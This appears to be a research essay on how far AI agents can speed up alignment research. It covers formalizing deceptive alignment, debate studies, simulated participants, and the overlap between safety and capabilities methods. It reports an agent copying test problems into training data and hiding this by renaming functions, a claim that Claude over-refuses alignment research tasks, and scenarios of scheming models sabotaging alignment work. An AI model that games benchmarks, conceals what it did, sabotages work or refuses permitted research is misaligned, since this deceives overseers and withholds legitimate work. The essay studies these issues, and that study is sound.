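A proof about debate depends on assumptions about the players and the judge. UK AISI plans to prove asymptotic guarantees, which hold if training converges as intended, and to combine them with evidence that it does converge. The institute says it is far from having safety cases of this kind. It also considers systematic human error a major problem for the correctness of debate. Proving theorems faster doesn't make human judges more reliable, though AI agents could work out how large an error each protocol can tolerate.

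### What the computer didn't check

The Lean and Mathlib communities used four criteria to certify the Riemann proof. Three were mechanical: the code had to compile, it had to prove the intended statement, and several independent checkers had to accept the proof. The fourth was that the statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly. This was already settled, because experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

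Alignment theory has no library of vetted statements. Suppose an agent delivers a flawless Lean proof that a protocol makes a model honest. Reviewers can skip the proof and check the definition of "honest". If the definition requires only that the protocol's judge reach the right verdict, a model counts as honest even if it misleads the judge about everything that doesn't affect the verdict. An agent that gets credit for finished proofs may well come to favor definitions like this, since they make theorems easier to prove.

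### The Fields medalists' objection

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would discuss and simplify it for years until it was fit for a textbook. The medalists fear that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster could destroy sources of new ideas.

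The Riemann proof illustrates this concern, because mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could follow why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his computer checks had finished without errors by November 21. His guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, was then still a working draft. The November 22 version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which the guide proves outright.

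Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standard for understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. AI can also help with explanation. Rubinstein's first 164 pages appeared one day after the proof, and within five days a 76,000-line version of the 17-million-line proof was available.

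For alignment theory, the objection matters less when a company only needs to know whether a protocol has a certain property under stated assumptions, because a proof that nobody understands is enough. Usually, though, theorists also want to know which assumptions are essential, since real models will violate some of them, and then the objection matters more. Agents can help by removing assumptions one at a time and looking for a new proof or a counterexample. But the medalists also point out that students develop the skills to make advances by working on problems. If alignment theorists learn to ask good questions by proving things, a field that hands all its proofs to agents may eventually have fewer people who can ask them.

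### Making "deceptive alignment" precise

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it wants to keep some other goal and expects good behavior to protect it. Most people can follow that sentence, but it is surprisingly hard to turn it into something an evaluation can measure. Here are three attempts, made up for illustration:

| Definition | How to test it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
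| The model breaks rules more often when it doesn't seem to be under test | Compare how often it breaks them in exam-like and ordinary prompts | It includes models that merely get careless in long office prompts, and misses one that is waiting for a rare opportunity |
| The model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested | Suppress its internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether it behaves worse | It includes models that are extra careful in exams but have no hidden goal |
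| The model has an unintended goal and behaves well in training to protect it | Identify the model's goals and their effect on its behavior | Nobody has agreed on what counts as a goal inside a neural network |

Each definition is closer to the original worry than the one before it, but harder to test. An agent could produce all three in a minute, along with a hundred others, and run the first two tests the same day, but someone would still have to decide how much of the worry each test leaves out.

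Africa argues that most of his team's agendas can't progress far without more conceptual work. His best evidence is that researchers on three of the five agendas say explicitly that they haven't yet found the right precise questions. For example, researchers who study a model's "persona" don't know whether to treat it as a cluster of internal states, a hidden variable or a state that the model keeps returning to. Africa expects AI to be useful for suggesting twenty possible formalizations, while people choose among them. He also reports a view that theoretical computer science should be slower to automate than machine learning, because it is hard to check whether someone has abstracted a problem correctly, whereas in machine learning brute force can partly replace intuition.

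The other evidence is weaker, and none of it measures how well AI can formalize a problem. Africa asks readers to suggest a benchmark that would. Africa mentions that people at Google DeepMind think evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than alignment itself, and that theory positions there are hard to fill. Anthropic's scalable oversight team seems to be training models on conceptually fuzzy tasks rather than working on the theory behind oversight. Claude refuses too many alignment research tasks, which Africa takes as a sign of blind spots that formalization might catch.

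There is a reasonable case that formalization is slowing alignment research, at least on one team. The case that AI can't formalize problems is much weaker, and a forecast based on what models could do in March deserves less confidence after this year's results in mathematics. But those results came from problems that people had already abstracted, so they are not evidence that AI is good at the step Africa is worried about.

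A benchmark for formalization would need a way to score definitions. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* treats translating conceptual challenges into measurable tasks as its own research area. Researchers could ask agents to define deceptive alignment, then check which definitions correctly separate deceptive model organisms from merely careless ones. Agents could then improve their definitions by trial and error. But whoever builds the deceptive models has already decided what deception is, so a definition could score perfectly by reproducing any mistake the builder made.

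Africa thinks better ways of checking theoretical work could quickly increase how much of it can be automated. For example, if a tool could derive testable predictions from a proposed formalization, much of the work would become ordinary experimental research. Building such a tool seems like a good project for a team with more AI agents than theorists.

### Deciding whether an argument is good enough

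Some questions remain open even after every definition is precise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that an AI system is safe. It rests on four claims:

1. The AI has become good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The AI won't become significantly less honest while in use.
4. The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

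Researchers can test the first claim with experiments and support the second partly with theorems such as completeness and soundness. Continued training and monitoring are relevant to the third, and engineers can study the fourth. But if each claim is 95% likely to be true and the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 81%. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the calculation doesn't show whether the argument needs a fifth claim that nobody has thought of.

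Carlsmith considers accurately estimating AI risk to be partly conceptual research, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence. People have a poor record on conceptual questions, and disagreements in philosophy and politics last for generations.

Carlsmith also sees reasons for hope. In 2025 he found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. Philosophers often agree on which work is excellent even when they disagree about the answers, so developers can use those judgments to train models. According to Africa, Carlsmith also thinks that people could check a safety case reasonably well using independent lines of evidence. Some skeptics suspect that this works only if people can follow every argument needed to align a superintelligence.

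### What an AI leaves out

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10, and repeating the experiments would only produce the same two numbers. According to the reader, the 1-millisecond sources had measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells and assumed that reabsorption was the cause, when the chemical was mostly drifting away. To find such an error, a scientist has to ask whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. Some of Carlsmith's examples of good empirical alignment research probably contain similar errors.

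Carlsmith agreed that science is full of conceptual thinking, but said his category depends on how people can evaluate a claim, not on how anyone came up with it. If an AI suggested that the chemical was drifting away, biologists could probably test that.

The reader then raised a harder problem. When an AI says that a paper looks good, people can't check that nothing important is missing, though they can usually check an omission that it points out. The reader had already seen models praise an idea without mentioning that it rested on a confusion.

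Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, the same is true in other fields. He said nobody can verify that an AI has suggested every improvement to a model's architecture either, yet companies will find ways to get good suggestions from it. He didn't count general pessimism about training as a reason why alignment would be harder to automate than capabilities research. The reader roughly agreed that commercial pressure would push companies to make AI good at conceptual work. Another participant proposed a more modest standard, that an AI shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations.

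The reply is plausible as a claim about how hard it is to get good ideas out of an AI, but it offers less reassurance about safety arguments, where a missed hole could do far more harm than a missed improvement to an architecture. A team could at least measure whether an AI meets the modest standard by giving it arguments with known holes and counting how many it finds. If an AI finds 90% of holes and its misses are independent, it would find every hole in an argument with five of them only about 59% of the time. Unknown holes are probably harder to find than known ones.

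### Is agent foundations serial?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals, make decisions and reason about a world that includes it. One of its topics is logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real reasoner may have to guess a distant digit of pi before it has time to calculate it. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market. Roughly, the probabilities are good if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Many theorems follow from this criterion.

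Researchers call agent foundations serial because much of it depends on central problems that nobody understands well enough to divide up. A proposed definition may also look right for years before someone finds its flaw. Solomonoff induction, for instance, describes an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors the simple ones. It can't run on any real computer, and it treats the predictor as standing outside the world it predicts, an assumption that a theory of real agents has to avoid.

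The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that some of this work was slow only because people think slowly. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An open online collaboration among mathematicians had failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so putting many people on a problem clearly wasn't enough. But the Navier–Stokes agents started with a precise question and years of human research, and agent foundations often lacks the precise question.

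Suppose a theorist needs ten attempts to find a good definition. If each attempt takes four months to work out what the definition implies and two months to understand why it fails and think of the next one, the search takes five years. If agents reduce the four months to a few days, it takes a little under two years. As long as a person has to do the thinking between attempts, more agents can shorten the remaining time only if trying several definitions at once reduces the number of rounds. So agent foundations is probably more serial than most alignment research, but much less serial than its history suggests.

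Some theory is easier to divide into separate problems. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from UK AISI's alignment team, proposes using safety cases to scale up alignment research. In a safety case based on debate, one group could study whether good debaters are honest while another studies whether they stay honest in use. This works once someone has written an argument whose parts fit together, and agent foundations mostly lacks such arguments.

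Many agents could work on a definition independently, as several mathematicians did in the 1930s when they tried to define what it means to calculate something by following rules. Their definitions looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, which helped convince people that they had found the right concept. A team could ask separate groups of agents to define "goal" or "honesty" without seeing one another's work, then have other agents try to prove the definitions equivalent. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it was in the 1930s, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Disagreement would also be useful, since each case that two definitions classify differently gives a theorist a concrete example to think about.

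## Human participants and value judgments

Theorists may one day let agents choose definitions, if agents become good enough at it. Other parts of safety research would need people no matter how capable agents became, either because the research is about how people behave or because the decision is theirs to make.

Theorems about debate assume arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, proposes experiments with people to measure how much small changes matter in practice. AISI also wants to know whether people who rate a model's answers with AI help tend to ignore that help or follow it uncritically, and whether auditors can stay attentive when nearly everything they review is harmless. Persuasion studies measure how far AI-written text can shift people's opinions. Developers also collect preferences, usually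 by asking people which of two answers is better, and somebody has to decide which values a model should follow when people disagree.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) argues that alignment training depends on human judgment at every stage, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system. Two of the weak points it identifies are people's limited attention and their contested values. Agents can help with limited attention by reading most of the material themselves, but more labor doesn't settle disagreements about values.

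### What one study took

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people whose beliefs might bias them. The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the others, one copy acted as a consultant and argued for a single answer, which was right half the time.

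Rahman and colleagues needed equal numbers of people with mainstream and skeptical views, so they first had 650 people fill in a survey, which typically took 9.5 minutes. They chose 68 of these people as judges, who completed 448 usable sessions with the consultant. They then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, which produced another 448 sessions. Each session lasted about 11 minutes.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final ten-point difference probably overstates debate's advantage somewhat, because Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges partly for how thoughtfully they had taken part in the first phase.

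The survey cost $1,973, including fees to the recruitment platform. The 896 sessions add up to about 164 hours, which would cost roughly $3,500 at the same rates. The total would be about $5,500, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on its nine weak-to-strong agents. The judges could also work in parallel, and those who took part in both phases worked for less than three hours each on average.

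This study was slow to run because its steps had to happen in order, not because of money or working hours. The researchers needed ethics approval before they could recruit anyone, survey results before they could choose judges, and the consultant sessions before they could choose the debaters' audience. Agents could build the website, prepare the claims, check the submissions and analyze the results, but they can't make 650 people answer a survey sooner.

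Some study designs are harder to organize. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 of the responses. In one of the five experiments, groups of participants had to be online at the same time, with a researcher in every chat room. A study of whether people come to rely too much on an AI system over six months also takes at least six months to run.

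### The speed limit

Amdahl's law applies to these studies, as to any other project. Suppose a study takes 50 weeks without agents, including ten weeks of recruitment, sessions and other human work that can't be sped up. If agents do the rest ten times faster, the study takes 14 weeks, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't get it below ten.

The possible speedup depends heavily on the human share:

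| Human share of the time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Once agents work ten times faster, shortening the human part of a project may save more time than speeding up the agents again. In the 50-week project, making the agents another ten times faster would save 3.6 weeks, while halving the human part would save five. A team could shorten that part by keeping a panel of people it has already screened, or by getting ethics approval once for a series of similar studies.

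The limit applies to each project, so a team with enough agents could run twenty studies at once. This works well if the studies are independent, but when each result determines what to test next, the team has to wait for people every time.

### Simulated participants

Researchers can avoid waiting for human participants by having a model simulate them. They give the model a description of a person, such as a 40-year-old conservative man, and it answers as that person might. Thousands of these "silicon participants" can finish a study in an afternoon.

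Simulated people sometimes match real people closely. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a correlation above 0.90 between the moral judgments of models and people. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) describes a project by Cui, Li and Zhou that repeated 156 psychology experiments with simulated people. The simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but generally overestimated their size. They reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as the kind of person. Oversight researchers often care most about interactions, because they want to know who is easily misled and under what conditions.

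Feroz and Kunst's own experiments show how a simulation can go wrong. They had an AI replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, to see whether conservatives would trust the headlines more. The edits had a clear effect on simulated readers with all six models used, but no effect on real readers. An agent that tested its edits only on simulated readers would therefore have reported success.

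In a second experiment, the AI changed how the headlines framed the issue, and real conservatives did trust them more. The simulations mostly predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. All six also predicted a stronger effect on people who identify strongly with their political side, which Feroz and Kunst didn't find in real readers. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller study, also found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behavior of 30 people.

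According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated answers depend on the model, the description of the person, the question's wording, the order of the options and the answer format. A research agent could try hundreds of combinations and would probably find one that gave the desired result.

Comparing the simulation with real data reduces this risk. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists examples. Researchers have compared offers in simulated bargaining games with records from real small-scale societies, and simulated shoppers with consumer surveys. But a new oversight method has no earlier human data to compare with, so somebody has to run at least one study with people first.

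### When the simulation assumes the answer

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate their human judges by giving it each person's background and COVID-19 beliefs. After a debate, these AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people, but they were not good stand-ins for the people they imitated. They reached the same verdict as the person in 66% of debates, and two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without any personal details agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%.

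*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows an even more basic problem. Judges chose between two statements about a technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy among the 92 people in the main debate experiment rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half had started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic plane. The researchers told AI judges to hold the same kinds of false belief.

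| Judges with a false general belief | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The human figures come from only 45 people, so the size of their improvement is uncertain. Still, a team using only Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate makes mistaken people worse, while a team using Gemini would have concluded the opposite.

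Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate, so the researchers had to instruct it to hold false beliefs. They also instructed the AI judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. But the study was meant to find out how readily people give up a false belief. A simulated judge's readiness to do so can come only from its instructions or from what the model has learned about people, so the simulation assumes an answer to the study's question.

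The same applies to studies of whether AI arguments mislead people. A simulated judge may detect a misleading argument that would fool most people, or it may miss one because it shares a weakness with the model that wrote the argument. Simulated participants are still useful for rehearsing a study, since they can reveal broken software and help researchers choose which of many versions to try on people. If a company plans to use an AI judge in training, testing that judge is appropriate because it isn't substituting for a human participant.

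### Experts and written principles

Researchers who study oversight also need to know which answers are correct. Nobody can supply the correct answers for an AI that outperforms every expert, so researchers use non-experts as overseers and experts to provide the answers, which is called sandwiching.

This uses scarce expertise efficiently, because experts need to answer each question only once. The debate study above used the same 100 pairs of statements for all its human judgments and for more than 75,000 AI judgments, though its researchers wrote the statements and didn't have experts verify them. Sandwiching assumes that a method that helps laypeople reach an expert's level would also help experts supervise something beyond their own level. It also treats any mistake the experts share as the truth.

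Written principles also save human labor. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and AI feedback replaces human ratings of harmfulness. The overview *Technical AI Safety* notes that people still have to oversee the principles. People also can't foresee every case, because nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

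Agents could do much of the work of finding where a model's principles conflict. Suppose a model is meant to respect users' choices and also to protect their health. These principles conflict when a user asks for help planning a ten-day fast. Agents could, for example, find 500 such conflicts and sort them into 12 types, leaving people with 12 questions to settle instead of 500.

### Deciding which values to follow

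Those twelve questions may have no answer that everyone accepts. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the usual description of alignment, as making AI systems act on human intentions or values, leaves too much open. For example, it doesn't specify whose values count. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. Talking to AI systems may itself change people's values.

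An agent might accurately predict what most people would say about the ten-day fast. That prediction would be useful, but somebody would still have to decide whether the majority's view should count at all, or whether to follow doctors, the user or the law.

How long a value judgment takes depends mostly on how much consultation people think the decision deserves. A company's staff could answer all twelve questions in an afternoon, while consulting the public in several countries might take a year. A company in a hurry may skip consultation without noticing, because benchmarks already contain value judgments. A test for political bias, for instance, includes somebody's view of what counts as neutral, and agents that optimize the score will apply that view.

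### Preference data and user tests in capabilities research

Capabilities researchers also need people. They collect ratings to make answers more helpful, and they test products on users. Simulated users have the same weaknesses as simulated judges when researchers use them to find out whether people enjoy talking to a new voice assistant.

Researchers can measure many improvements in capabilities without asking anyone's opinion. Companies with popular products can also compare two versions on real users, who don't need to be recruited or screened. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities can ultimately be measured by results such as revenue, whereas measuring alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong.

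Product data can't replace most of the safety studies, because people who have been misled may still be satisfied. In the debate study with 507 participants, 80 people heard from a single AI consultant instead of two debaters. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. A company that measured only its users' confidence would have counted the consultant as an improvement.

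## Methods that safety and capabilities research share

Most experiments on AI models don't need human participants, and many involve post-training, which is further training for a model that has already learned to predict text. The steps are nearly the same whether researchers want a more useful model or a safer one.

### Two experiments side by side

*Agent-R²* (2026) is a capabilities project that trains a small open model to do office work with files and software tools. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains similar models to use tools safely, for example by refusing criminal requests and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in data. Both projects score the model with rubrics, which are task-specific lists of criteria, and train it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times and learns to favor the attempts that score above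 the group's average.

| Step | Capabilities: *Agent-R²* | Safety: Loye and colleagues | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate data | Synthetic office tasks | 2,353 synthetic tasks, 2,000 of them harmful requests | Same method, different content |
| Write rubrics | One per task | One per task | Same |
| Fine-tune on good examples | 3,000 examples, as a first stage | Safe examples, as a rival method for comparison | Same technique |
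| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO | Same |
| Grade the attempts | An AI judge scores the finished files | Programs check the tool calls, and an AI judge decides whether the model refused | Similar |
| Infrastructure | A sandbox with files and tools | Simulated environments with tools | Same |
| Goal | Work that meets the requirements | Less harm, with little loss of usefulness | Different |

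Safety and capabilities researchers also share some benchmarks. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model uses software tools correctly. Capabilities researchers try to raise their models' scores on it, and Loye and colleagues used it to check that their models were still useful after safety training. For the open model Qwen3-8B, average risk on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the function-calling score fell from 83.7 to 79.5.

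The study had to check usefulness as well as risk. Its lowest average risk, 6.9%, came from applying a rival training method to another open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. But the training had broken that model, and its function-calling score had fallen from 68.4 to zero. An agent that saw only the risk scores would have chosen this as the best result.

### Skills that carry over

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an untuned model, one high-end AI chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write code. Claude first tested Gemma on 20 problems, and it solved none. Claude then looked for training data online and wrote a filter to remove test questions. The first training run, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time, so Claude cut the data to 20,000. It then fixed a loading failure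 caused by a missing file and trained the model again on 30,000 examples. The final score was 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model use.

An agent would need almost all the same skills if the benchmark tested for deception instead of code, and Chen and colleagues' agents used these skills on ten safety failures. An agent that can run capabilities experiments can therefore also do a lot of empirical safety work, so the ability to automate both should arrive at about the same time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* says that Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did, and attributes this kind of gain to ordinary capabilities work.

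Producing safety training data also relies on general methods. Kutasov and colleagues made their ethical-advice data in six steps. They split Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into sections. Claude then invented scenarios, drafted a user's question, revised it, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section. Leaving out the revision of the question raised the trained model's misbehavior rate only from about 1% of tests to 2%, while leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%. A company could use the same process to produce legal or medical advice. Only the constitution and the misbehavior tests are specific to safety, and an agent could run the comparisons whether or not the data is for safety.

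Agents also have similar weaknesses in both fields. The best agent in Rank and colleagues' study averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' finished models. But on function calling, one agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%. Google was building a general-purpose model, whereas the agent had to improve only one score. A safety agent has the same advantage when it fixes a single failure, so its success is weak evidence that it could make a whole model safe. These agents ran on models from early 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better at both kinds of task.

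Agents also cheat in similar ways in both fields. An AI judge flagged 23 cases in which agents had contaminated their training data with benchmark material. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, was responsible for 12 of these cases, across 84 runs. It once copied test problems into its training data and tried to hide this by adding "_custom" to the function names. Chen and colleagues' agents also built training data that imitated benchmarks, so a tool that detects such data is useful to both fields.

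Safety filters can block safety experiments, a problem that capabilities experiments mostly avoid. Loye and colleagues needed examples of models handling harmful requests, and they used Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because safety filters often blocked GPT-5.1 from producing them. A safety team may need special access before its agents can do work that would be routine on another subject.

### Will companies solve evaluation anyway?

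Shared methods give companies a commercial reason to solve some of the problems that hold up safety research, as Carlsmith argues in the case of evaluation. Models already reward hack on the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. Sycophancy could also hurt a company that asks AI for a plan to build more advanced AI, since the model might repeat the company's mistaken assumptions and the plan would fail. Companies also want AI to design products, devise business strategies and find cancer treatments, where good work is hard to recognize quickly. A strategy's profits may take years to appear, which is too slow and gives too few examples for training. If companies learn to evaluate such work, alignment researchers can probably use the same methods.

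Rubrics are an early example of a shared method. Other researchers had used them to train models in medical and scientific reasoning before Loye and colleagues adapted them to agent safety. They worked for agent safety because someone could list much of what safe behavior required, such as calling one tool before another. Programs could check every criterion except whether the model had refused. But nobody can yet write such a list for judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model isn't scheming.

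Carlsmith gives several reasons not to be too reassured by the commercial incentives. The most important is that alignment research, especially its conceptual part, may be harder to evaluate than capabilities research or other sciences. Another is that mistakes in safety work can be harder to recover from. When reward hacking ruins a training run, the company loses time and compute but can try again, whereas if it leaves a serious flaw in a safety case, the company may release a dangerous model and not get another chance. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve a grader only until its remaining errors cost less than fixing them would, so a grader that is good enough for sales reports could still be far too unreliable for a safety case.

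Methods for evaluating AI research in biology and other sciences may also come too late to help alignment research. During very rapid AI progress, companies might concentrate on automating capabilities research and leave those sciences until little time remains for alignment. Companies might also avoid the evaluation problem by training models on measurable tasks until their general ability carries over to everything else. Carlsmith warns that this could require much more powerful models, which would be more likely to scheme. A scheming model could also do honest work in biology and sabotage only alignment research, so success in biology would no longer be good evidence that models can be trusted with alignment research.

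Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the ability would carry over even without scheming. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this skill may not come from training on measurable tasks alone. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can also train models on human feedback about writing or similar tasks. That wouldn't work for tasks that people systematically misjudge. Progress on ordinary office work is therefore encouraging for the parts of safety research that people can already judge, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

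### Safety work that makes models more capable

Capabilities research can also benefit from safety research. The most prominent example, according to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that advance both fields, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. This method made models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

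Better oversight can also make models more capable. In 2024, OpenAI trained critic models that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Correcting such errors makes the data better for training any model. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, adding a critic also made the solver somewhat better at math. Interpretability could help too, since a tool that strengthens a model's internal signal for honesty might also strengthen one for careful reasoning.

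Researchers disagree about how much safety teams should worry that the two fields share methods. The LessWrong post argues that AI's weaknesses in weighing evidence, messy conceptual reasoning and tasks without a known answer hold back both fields. Fixing any of these weaknesses would speed up AI development and leave less time for safety work that AI can't accelerate much, such as getting laws passed. The post also predicts that trust will be a bigger obstacle than skill to handing important alignment research to AI.

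The commenter who praised Opus 5.5 thinks skills can be separated more cleanly than this. The commenter's analogy is that someone could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making them much better at it in English. Capabilities researchers have often told the commenter that a philosophy dataset wouldn't help much because it is too far from what people use models for. AI companies also put so much effort into automating their own research that outsiders could add little. The commenter worries more about skills that could help an AI take over and that companies aren't already training, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around a model.

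The analogy works well for knowledge that only one subject needs, but less well for general judgment. The post's example is telling models to think step by step, a prompting trick that helped in many subjects. The commenter considers this an exception. Still, if a safety team found a reliable way to train AI to judge arguments without known answers, companies would probably also use it for business plans and research proposals, given the commercial demand Carlsmith describes.

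Carlsmith accepts some of this risk because companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety team's contribution is likely to be small, and a meaningful safety benefit could easily outweigh it. Safety teams can also focus on using AI labor well once it exists, which needn't speed up its arrival. But if a company would soon have built the same tool anyway, the safety benefit of building it first is also small, so a safety team adds most by doing work that companies have little reason to do themselves.

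### Work without a commercial counterpart

Customers notice when a model flatters them or leaks their data, so companies have a reason to fix these failures. They have much less reason to check whether a model that behaves well in ordinary use would sabotage its work in rare circumstances, because an assistant that spoils one report in 10,000 is still an excellent product. But a model that handles a million programming tasks a day and plants a security hole in one of every 10,000 would plant 100 a day. Average quality would hardly change, and customers might never trace the holes to the model.

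The same is true of research that is useful only for judging whether a model is safe. Building model organisms with hidden goals doesn't improve a product, and neither does working out whether a detector that finds planted goals would also find ones that arise naturally. A company that fears a disaster has some reason to pay for this work. But other people would bear much of the harm, so the company may spend less on it than the risk justifies.

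A safety team can borrow tools from capabilities research for most of the steps the two fields share, such as generating data, training models and running agents. It is unlikely to find ready-made tests for rare sabotage or methods for interpreting the results. Its researchers' time is better spent developing these than slightly improving a training pipeline.

### Why the labels are disputed

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities work as improving and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and consistent with human values. Making a system more reliable fits both definitions. For example, Loye and colleagues' training method raised Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hallucination in tool use from 33.6 to 61.6, making the model both safer and more useful.

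Another proposal is to sort research by its goal. Capabilities research mostly improves average performance by finding out what works, while alignment research tries to prevent the worst behavior and understand how a model thinks. This separates the extremes well, but a lot of work falls in between. For example, training a model to resist attacks aims to prevent worst-case behavior but is mostly engineering.

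People also classify the same experiment differently depending on their threat model, even if they agree on its results. For someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI agents or that hidden instructions will hijack them, Loye and colleagues' work is clearly safety research, since it makes both less likely. Someone who mainly fears scheming may see it as closer to capabilities research, because it wasn't designed to find or remove hidden goals and it makes agents easier to sell, which brings in money for more powerful ones.

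*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and training compute. If scores on a benchmark have risen reliably with general capability, a safety team should hesitate before assigning agents to it, because the next model may improve on it anyway. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important, so researchers still need a threat model to choose between benchmarks.

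## Whether safety research trails by a model generation

Agents can spend two months raising a model's score on a safety benchmark, only for the next model to do better without their help. A more serious worry is that automation will bring new models so quickly that most safety findings are out of date before anyone can use them. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can study some safety questions only once a certain model exists, because weaker models don't show the behavior.
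2. The study takes time, even if agents do most of the work.
3. Automated capabilities research shortens the wait for the next model.
4. If the wait shrinks by more than the study does, the findings describe a model that a stronger one has already replaced.

*IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, gives an early version of the argument. It warns that AI could go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable and alien ones in less than a year. According to the chapter, descendants of current alignment techniques would mostly work on the human-level systems, but the more capable ones would pose a fundamentally new problem. How much this matters depends on how many questions the first step covers and on whether findings about one model hold for the next.

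### A worked example

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months, and a safety study takes four months from the day a model is ready. The findings then arrive two months before the next generation. If automation makes capabilities research three times faster and safety research 1.5 times faster, a new generation arrives every two months and the study takes about 2.7 months, so it finishes about three weeks after the next generation arrives.

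| Capabilities speedup | Safety speedup | A generation lasts | The study takes | Findings arrive |
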